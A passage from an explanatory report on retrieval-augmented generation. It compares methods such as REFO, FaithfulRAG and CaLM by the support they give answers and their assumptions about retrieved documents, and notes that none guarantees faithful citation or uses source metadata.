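| TrustMargin | Support from the passages, if it chooses the answer based on them | They may be wrong, especially if their answer seems implausible |
| SPARK | Influence, as far as the training rewarded it | They are about as reliable as in training |
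| REFO | Support and more attention to the document | The document is right |
| FaithfulRAG | Support, with fewer misreadings | The document is right, though parts may be irrelevant |
| CaLM | Support from the cited documents | The whole collection is trustworthy |
| Quoted passages | An easier check of support | Nothing |

None of these methods guarantees a faithful citation, meaning one to a document that influenced the answer. Context-aware decoding makes the retrieved document influence the answer more, but it doesn't produce citations. CaLM checks citations, but not whether the cited documents influenced the answer. A system could combine the two, but someone would still have to alter the cited document and ask the question again to see whether the combination worked.

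None of the rules uses a document's publisher, date or channel either. CounterRefine's search returns each page's title and address with its text, but the program that checks revisions doesn't use the title or address. These could distinguish the two Eastmere notices that produce identical scores, because a search can find the genuine notice on the council's own website.
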